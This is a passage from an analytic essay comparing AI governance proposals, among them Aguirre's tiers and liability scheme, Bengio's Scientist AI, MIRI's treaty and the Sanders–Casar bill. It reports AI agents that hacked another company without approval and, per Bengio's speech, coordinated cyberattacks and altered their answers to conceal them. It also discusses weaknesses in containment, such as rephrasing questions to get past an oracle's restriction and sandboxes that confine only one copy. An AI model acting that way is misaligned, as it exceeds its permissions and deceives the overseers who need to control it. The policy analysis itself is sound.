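These features would let officials check the amount of computation without seeing anyone's data or models. They wouldn't show whether a model was general or autonomous, so people would still have to examine each system to apply the tiers.

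### Strict liability and the exemptions

New regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre would therefore start by clarifying who pays for harm, which legislators could do before detailed technical standards exist.

Building or operating AI with all three properties would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that also covers the use of explosives. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that a company had been careless. It would also be joint and several, so each responsible company could have to pay for all the harm. If a model trained by one company, adapted by another and hosted by a third caused $30 million of damage, the victims could collect the full amount from the host, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Executives and directors would be personally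 liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could also halt dangerous work before it hurt anyone.

A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which victims have to prove fault, if its system met any one of these conditions:

- **Small:** it uses at least ten times less computation than the ceilings allow.
- **Weak:** it performs below expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
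- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it for.
- **Passive:** it has very little ability, even after modest modification, to act or do complex many-step tasks without direct human involvement.
- **Guaranteed:** it is provably safe and controllable, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

Small systems would need only a credible estimate of their computation, while an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case for larger ones.

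The exemption for small systems could undo much of the scheme, because it applies even to systems with all three properties. If regulators set the limit at 10^26 operations, the highest level Aguirre's wording allows, it could exempt some of the leading models of 2026, unless the computation behind their training data put them over the limit. Regulators could set it lower, but would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

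The exemption for weak systems also uses a different test from the tiers. It is based on how well a system does the tasks it is intended for, while the test for strong intelligence is based on the tasks it does best. A company could take a model that matches experts at chemistry, describe it as a shopping assistant, show that it is worse than a good salesperson, and claim the exemption. Using the tiers' test for the exemption as well would solve this.

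Even well-drafted liability gives too little protection against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would create an expected damage of $100 billion, but its own expected loss would be at most $5 billion. Personal liability strengthens the deterrent for the people in charge, but nobody can sue after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that, in the long run, liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants regulation to replace it for that purpose.

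### How much survives "can easily be made to"

Aguirre's test for autonomy covers what a system can easily be made to do as well as what it does when sold. Otherwise, a company could sell a capable model as a passive tool and let its customers turn it into an agent by adding a few lines of scaffolding.

Aguirre concedes that this may be very easy. In a footnote, he writes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. A system that can answer expert questions in many fields can also answer "What should I do next?", so a short program could turn it into an agent, just as a short program could for the Scientist AI's Predictor. People have shown great interest in building agents. According to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, OpenClaw, free software for running AI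 agents, and projects derived from it became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history in early 2026.

Four of the eight types of system are already autonomous, so the wording doesn't affect them. The other four would move up a tier if someone could easily make them autonomous.

| System as sold | Tier as sold | Tier if autonomy is easy to add |
|---|---|---|
| Neither general nor expert-level | RT-0 | RT-1 |
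| General, below expert level | RT-1 | RT-2 |
| Narrow, expert-level | RT-1 | RT-2 |
| General and expert-level | RT-2 | RT-3 |

If it is always easy to make a general expert that only answers questions autonomous, that type of system moves into RT-3. It is the only one of the seven types outside RT-3 that would move, but it is the most useful of the passive systems. Every general system that matches human experts would then need prior approval and a guarantee, so the rule would restrict a combination of two properties instead of three. Aguirre drew the same line in 2024, except that he then opposed systems better than people, while this rule would restrict systems that merely equal experts. The word "easily" could therefore undo the narrowing he achieved by adding autonomy.

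Aguirre suggests two ways to keep a general, expert-level AI passive. Developers could train "myopic" models with little ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Neither looks secure, because scaffolding can supply some of the planning a myopic model lacks by dividing a task into small questions. A user can also get around an oracle's restriction by changing "How should I do this?" to "Would these steps work?" Under Aguirre's wording, even a Scientist AI that matched experts would belong in RT-3, although its designers specifically intend it not to be an agent.

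The techniques Bengio and colleagues recommend for limiting each property separately have the same weakness. To limit a system's autonomy, a developer can confine it to a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do little harm. The developer can also use unlearning to limit generality, or choose a less capable model for an easy task. But a sandbox limits only the copy inside it, and anyone who has the weights can run another copy outside. The results of safety tests on the passive version may not apply to that copy. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence that a language model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it works as an agent than when it works as a chatbot.

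More systems would remain permitted if regulators considered who could make them autonomous. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for automated use, limit how many questions each customer asks, and refuse to connect the model to outside tools. Its customers would find it harder to build an agent, so regulators could reasonably treat the system as passive. A model with published weights would have no such protection. But this reading would let the company hosting a model make it autonomous whenever it liked, unless the licence forbade it, and that company has the strongest commercial reason to do so.

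Regulators would also need a way to measure "easily". They could give a team of engineers a week and a fixed budget to turn a model into an agent, then compare the number of long tasks it completed without help against a limit. But a model that passed one year might fail the next because someone had published better scaffolding, so a company could lose its licence without changing the model.

### The case for tool AI

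Aguirre argues that people can get "(almost) everything humanity wants" from tool AI, meaning AI that stays under meaningful human control. People must make the important decisions, and any autonomy the tool has must have guaranteed limits. This is stricter than requiring a system to lack one of the three properties, since a self-driving car lacks one but wouldn't fully qualify without those guaranteed limits.

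His first argument is that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought GPT-4's generation of models could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. Aguirre also points out that narrow systems can be superhuman with very little computation. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Developers could also use half of a fixed amount of computation for general training and half for training in one field, which would produce a system with near-human general ability and superhuman ability in that field. Or they could connect several models and ordinary programs that exchange messages people can read.

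Aguirre also thinks tools would be better for workers. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as machines take over more parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines can replace people entirely. Tools that leave people some of the work would therefore raise productivity without the collapse in wages, though he still expects many people to lose their jobs.

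Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer. But he considers waiting much less risky than rushing, because people can still build AGI later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will get the benefits. Almost everyone may get them if the wait lasts a few years, but if it lasts several decades, a large share of the people now alive would die first. Bostrom's objection to a long halt therefore applies to Aguirre as well as to MIRI.

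Webb's estimate is a judgement about economic growth, so it is weak evidence of how much faster medicine would advance with better AI. The narrow systems are stronger evidence, but only for well-defined problems like protein folding. For open-ended research, Aguirre's case depends on general tools, and it is most convincing if those include passive systems that match experts. A scientist could then ask one system about chemistry, statistics and trial design, and still decide what to do. If the wording on autonomy puts such systems in RT-3, researchers would be left with narrow tools and general ones that are less expert than they are. Those would still be useful, but they are much less likely to provide almost everything people want.

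Aguirre has since put more emphasis on tools built for particular purposes, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*. The institute's episode notes list limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system, liability and international cooperation. Purpose-built tools are closer to Drexler's services than to a general oracle, and any one of them is harder to turn into a broadly capable agent. Limits on access would also help keep general models whose weights stay private away from people who would add the missing autonomy.

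## The same systems under each proposal

All six proposals would, or very probably would, leave AlphaFold legal. They differ on general models, agents and groups of services. The table applies them to six systems. "No goals" is Bengio's proposal, "no full autonomy" is Mitchell and colleagues', "bounded services" is Drexler's, and "no triple combination" is Aguirre's, from *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Not all of these people were proposing laws, so the verdicts treat each recommendation as if a government had enacted it.

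| System | No goals | No full autonomy | Bounded services | MIRI's treaty | Sanders–Casar bill | No triple combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| A self-driving car | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A leading general model of late 2026 that only answers questions | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted if older than the treaty | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
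| The same model working as an agent for a day | Forbidden | Depends on its confinement | Forbidden | Permitted if older than the treaty | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| A superhuman Scientist AI | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Narrow services that software coordinates | Depends on their training | Depends on the software | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on the services | Depends on human control |

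In the last column, "forbidden" means that a developer would need a safety guarantee that nobody can yet give. The Statement on Superintelligence, which has no column, would forbid only the Scientist AI, unless regulators treated a very large collection of services as one system.

### Verdicts that depend on wording

Training AlphaFold took far too little computation to trigger monitoring under the treaty. Aguirre puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations and AlphaFold's at a hundred-thousandth of that, which is a fiftieth of the treaty's monitoring threshold. Whether the bill covers AlphaFold is less clear, because Roll Call reports that one of the bill's precursor traits is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, and AlphaFold can predict the shape of a toxin as well as that of a medicine. A prosecutor would have to argue that knowing the shape amounts to uplift,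 and Casar's enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs suggests that he wouldn't want that argument to succeed.

A self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, so a strict rule against goals forbids it. LawZero is more tolerant in practice. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that autonomous cars already make harmful mistakes faster than anyone can verify their decisions, but they also suggest that the Scientist AI could judge whether steering left would avoid hitting a child, which assumes a car with a guardrail attached.

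Mitchell and colleagues' scale permits the car because it runs only the code its manufacturer installed. A rule about oversight would treat it much more harshly, because it can drive all day without anyone's approval. Aguirre counts the car as autonomous and narrow, but a car that drove as well as the best human drivers would also count as strong in intelligence. Aguirre would then require its manufacturer to register it before training and win approval for a safety case, but would still not hold the company strictly liable.

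The general model fails Bengio's test even if it only answers questions, because its developer trained it on people's approval of its answers. Drexler's line excludes it because of its breadth. He accepts that companies now adapt general models to particular jobs, so he might tolerate one behind a narrow service, but a rule about individual systems would still exclude it. The bill would probably cover it under the precursor traits, as it would Claude Opus 5.5.

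The rule against full autonomy is the only one that clearly gives a different result when the model starts to work as an agent. The change makes little difference under limits on computation. An agent that ran for a whole day at Aguirre's maximum rate of 10^20 operations a second would use 8.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of his cap on total computation. MIRI's treaty does not take scaffolding into account, so it would allow an old model either to answer questions or to run a company.

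The bill would forbid some of Drexler's services even if they weren't superintelligent, because they would design, train and test new services, and the bill forbids systems that can automate AI research and development. A fixed set of services that forecasts a shop's sales and orders its stock would probably be legal. Bengio's proposal would allow or rule out each service depending on how developers trained it. Training a forecaster to match past sales figures gives it no goal, but training it on the profits that follow its forecasts might give it one.

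Aguirre explicitly welcomes composite systems and gives Drexler's work as an example. He would let the whole system be highly general and highly capable if none of its parts came close to AGI and people kept strict control. If the coordinating software chose its own tasks, the system would have all three properties. An inspector would have to examine that software as well as the services to find out whether it did.

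### Whether today's leading models have all three properties

OpenAI released a model called Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Little follows from his remark, because people use the term in very different ways. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for example, reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. Aguirre's three tests are more useful than the term "AGI".

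Generality is easy to judge, since he already counted GPT-4 as general. In March 2025 he rated o3 as strong in intelligence and thought that, with tools and scaffolding, it might match experts in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. The proof about fluid flow and the flaws that AI found in Linux are more recent evidence.

Most AI models lacked autonomy in early 2025. Aguirre wrote then that most couldn't carry out complex plans that required high accuracy. He gave an 85% chance that developers would bring planning up to human level by combining known techniques, and the evidence since then supports him. The copies of Claude that ported Bun wrote far more code than their one supervisor could read. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face acted without a supervisor's approval. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio said that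 AI agents had coordinated their cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide what they had done. Nobody had authorised any of this, so these agents were capable of consequential, many-step work without significant oversight.

By Aguirre's tests, the leading models are strong in all three properties, and their developers have already crossed his line. Most of the evidence about autonomy comes from different companies' models working on software, where agents can check their own work. A particular model might still fall short of experts across the "broad range of tasks" that the test for intelligence requires. But the test for autonomy covers whatever someone can easily make a system do, so a company couldn't avoid the strictest licensing tier by selling its model as a chatbot.

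The same models don't meet Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI, a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. They fit a category just below it that he calls expert-competitive, with "significant but limited autonomy". He writes that governments should prohibit full AGI and manage expert-competitive systems. His tiers are stricter, because they require a guarantee for any system strong in all three properties. A regulator who applied the tiers literally would have to take the leading models off the market, even though the definition would allow them to be licensed.

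That choice is harder now than when Aguirre wrote. He warned that a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once people are using it, and he wanted governments to stop developers before they built one. If governments applied his proposal today, they would start by withdrawing systems that people already use.

### The superhuman Scientist AI

The proposals disagree most about a Scientist AI that outperforms everyone, which nobody has built. It would have no goals and would run no code of its own, so Bengio's proposal and Mitchell and colleagues' both permit it. The other four forbid it or probably would, because it would be general, need far more training than the treaty allows, and beat people in most domains. A short program could also turn it into an agent.

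Yet Bengio was among the first to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which would forbid developing such a system for now. Fornasiere and colleagues also link to the Statement in LawZero's overview of the Scientist AI, where they describe how widely people recognise the risks of AI.

Bengio's speech to the Security Council suggests how the two positions fit together, though he named neither the Statement nor the Scientist AI. He said that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. He also called for AI that is safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee it, and said he was working towards AI that demonstrably stays under human control. On this view, a prohibition applies to everyone until someone has a design that experts trust, and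 he hopes to provide that design.

The position is consistent, but it limits LawZero more than the name "Scientist AI" might suggest. LawZero would have to win scientific consensus with versions that fall short of superintelligence. Its theorem isn't enough for this, because nobody can calculate the quantities in it. Good results from a small Predictor also might not hold for a much larger one. Even if scientists agreed, the public could still refuse consent. But a prohibition that worked would reduce the need for a superhuman Predictor, since there would be no superhuman agents for it to screen.

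The Sanders–Casar bill provides no such route because its ban on superintelligence is permanent. Even if the Scientist AI were proved safe, Congress would have to amend the law before anyone could build a superhuman version. Bengio can support the Statement while working towards such a system, but he couldn't build it under this bill.

### Who has to comply

| Proposal | Who has to comply | What happens to those who don't |
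|---|---|---|
| No goals | Everyone who trains a powerful model | A guardrail can screen their agents, if they agree to use it |
| No full autonomy | Everyone who runs a capable model | A host can cut off its customers, but not people with their own copy |
| Bounded services | Everyone able to build a general agent | Superhuman services might help others defend themselves |
| MIRI's treaty | Every country with many AI chips | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, then military strikes |
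| Sanders–Casar bill | People and companies in the United States | Prison or dissolution; abroad, diplomacy and export controls |
| No triple combination | AI companies and chip makers, with at least the American and Chinese governments behind them | Liability, refused licences and chips that stop working |

LawZero can build a system without goals regardless of what others do, and the system would be useful even if it were the only one. This is an advantage over a ban on superintelligence, which fails if a single capable state defects. But the advantage applies only to building the Scientist AI, not to avoiding agents. If LawZero succeeds and ten companies keep building agents with goals, those agents will still be dangerous, except for whatever harm the guardrail prevents.

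Bengio evidently doesn't think his design is enough. AFP's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that he wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

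The more people a rule applies to, the less likely it is that all of them will obey it. Suppose ten companies could train a superintelligence, and each has a 98% chance of obeying a ban for the next decade. If their decisions are independent, there is an 82% chance that all ten obey. Now suppose a million people have downloaded a model that they could turn into a fully autonomous agent. Even if each of them is 99.9999% likely to obey a ban on doing so, the chance that they all do is only 37%. One hobbyist's agent would usually do much less damage than one superintelligence, though, so a rule on autonomy can still be worth having if some people break it, while a single violation could defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

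This is why critics object to a purely American ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an agency to oversee AI and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the bill, and had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Sanders and Casar would seek agreements abroad and use export controls, which can slow a country that buys its chips but do little against one that makes its own.

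Some legislators elsewhere want similar laws. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a British legislator comparing superintelligence to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres. It also reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with lawmakers in other countries on bans of their own. The American government is a greater obstacle. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Roll Call reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

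Aguirre thinks an agreement between the United States and China can work only after each has decided, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. He points out that armies have chosen not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. He concedes that outsiders have a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they badly want. That record is evidence against any plan that relies on coercing a great power, including the last stages of MIRI's. It is weaker evidence against inspections, which can reassure two governments once both have decided to stop.

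If chips needed regular permission to run, a government could withhold it from a company or country that broke the rules. This would be stronger than persuasion but wouldn't require bombing a data centre. The government would first have to persuade chip makers to build in the controls, and older chips would keep working without them.

### The dangers that remain

A very capable system that only answers questions can still help someone build a weapon. This is the main danger that remains under Bengio's proposal, and it also remains under Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. LawZero would restrict access to the Scientist AI and have another copy of it filter harmful questions. Aguirre trusts such safeguards less. He would have regulators assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless there is very strong assurance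 of their security. The bill addresses this danger most directly because it forbids the ability to help with weapons, whatever the system's other properties.

Restricting access also makes concentration of power worse. If only a few organisations may question a superhuman Predictor, they can foresee markets, elections and military campaigns better than everyone else. The system gives them this advantage even if it has no goals of its own, because they supply the goals. In his speech, Bengio listed power concentration alongside misuse and loss of control, but his design addresses loss of control more than the other two. A public body could hold the Predictor and publish the questions people ask it, which would make abuse easier to notice, though some questions would be too dangerous to publish.

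Limits on computation would shift some power to governments. Aguirre admits that his plan would look much like nationalising computation within a country. He considers this much safer than a merger between a government and the companies with the most powerful AI, and he would leave room for public and decentralised projects below the limit. MIRI's proposed treaty would give the United States and China vetoes that no other country would have. Drexler's services could spread power more widely if many companies supplied them and no single company owned the software that connected them.

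Small systems can also have dangerous expertise. A virology system trained with as little computation as AlphaFold would be legal under MIRI's treaty, and its developer wouldn't have to report it. It would be an acceptable service by Drexler's standards, and it could lack both goals and autonomy. The Statement doesn't cover it. Aguirre would put it in a higher tier as a special case, and the bill would ban it for its ability to help with biological weapons. Neither relies on agency, generality or superintelligence to restrict it, which suggests that any of these proposals needs a separate rule for dangerous subjects.

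Large numbers of agents can be dangerous even if none of them is superhuman. A thousand agents working around the clock at human speed do 24,000 hours of work in a day, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work. The OpenAI agents that broke out attacked another company without being superintelligent. The Statement would allow all of these agents, and MIRI's treaty would allow any number of agents built on old models, as long as their owners had registered the chips. A rule against goals or full autonomy deals with this danger much better, if people obey it.

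Aguirre's limit on running speed might help, because it counts agents that exchange results as one system, but how much it helps depends on the model. He estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 operations a second to keep pace with human thought. A thousand such agents would have to be reported but would use only 3% of the limit, which would allow about 33,000. But o3 used so much computation on a set of visual puzzles that matching human speed would have taken about 10^20 operations a second, so a single copy would have reached the limit. The protection is therefore very uneven, and the number of agents allowed will rise as models become more efficient.

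### Which proposals fit together

MIRI's treaty and a rule against full autonomy complement each other well. The treaty would stop developers from training much stronger models, and the rule would limit what people let existing models do. Each would also check something the other doesn't. The treaty's inspectors would count chips, while the rule's inspectors would look at agents' permissions and have far more people to visit.

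A low limit on computation would also help Drexler's proposal. Companies have preferred one large general model partly because joining many small systems takes more engineering. Aguirre argues that a limit on computation would make the modular path the more practical one by ruling out the giant model. His own ceiling was above anything developers had used when he proposed it, so it would have changed few decisions at the time, while MIRI's limit would have changed many. Drexler's services would still need a rule on autonomy for the software that connects them.

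Bengio's guardrail can be added to any proposal that leaves some agents legal. It could screen the actions of a self-driving car, an old model running under the treaty, or an agent licensed by Aguirre's regulators. It is harder to combine with Drexler's line against general systems, because a Predictor that assesses every kind of action has to be general. A government that wanted both would have to make an exception for one general system and guard it closely.

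Aguirre also says he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would move all frontier AI development into a single international organisation. Compliance would be much easier to check because inspectors would have only one developer to watch. But the plan would also concentrate extraordinary power in one place, and he thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

The bill is the hardest proposal to combine with the others. It would outlaw Drexler's development services, a superhuman Scientist AI, and the general models that MIRI's treaty and Mitchell and colleagues would leave in use. Exempting older models and narrowing the list of traits would remove most of these conflicts. An exemption for systems without goals would be harder to apply, because the new department couldn't rely on tests of the finished system and would have to start inspections before training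 began.
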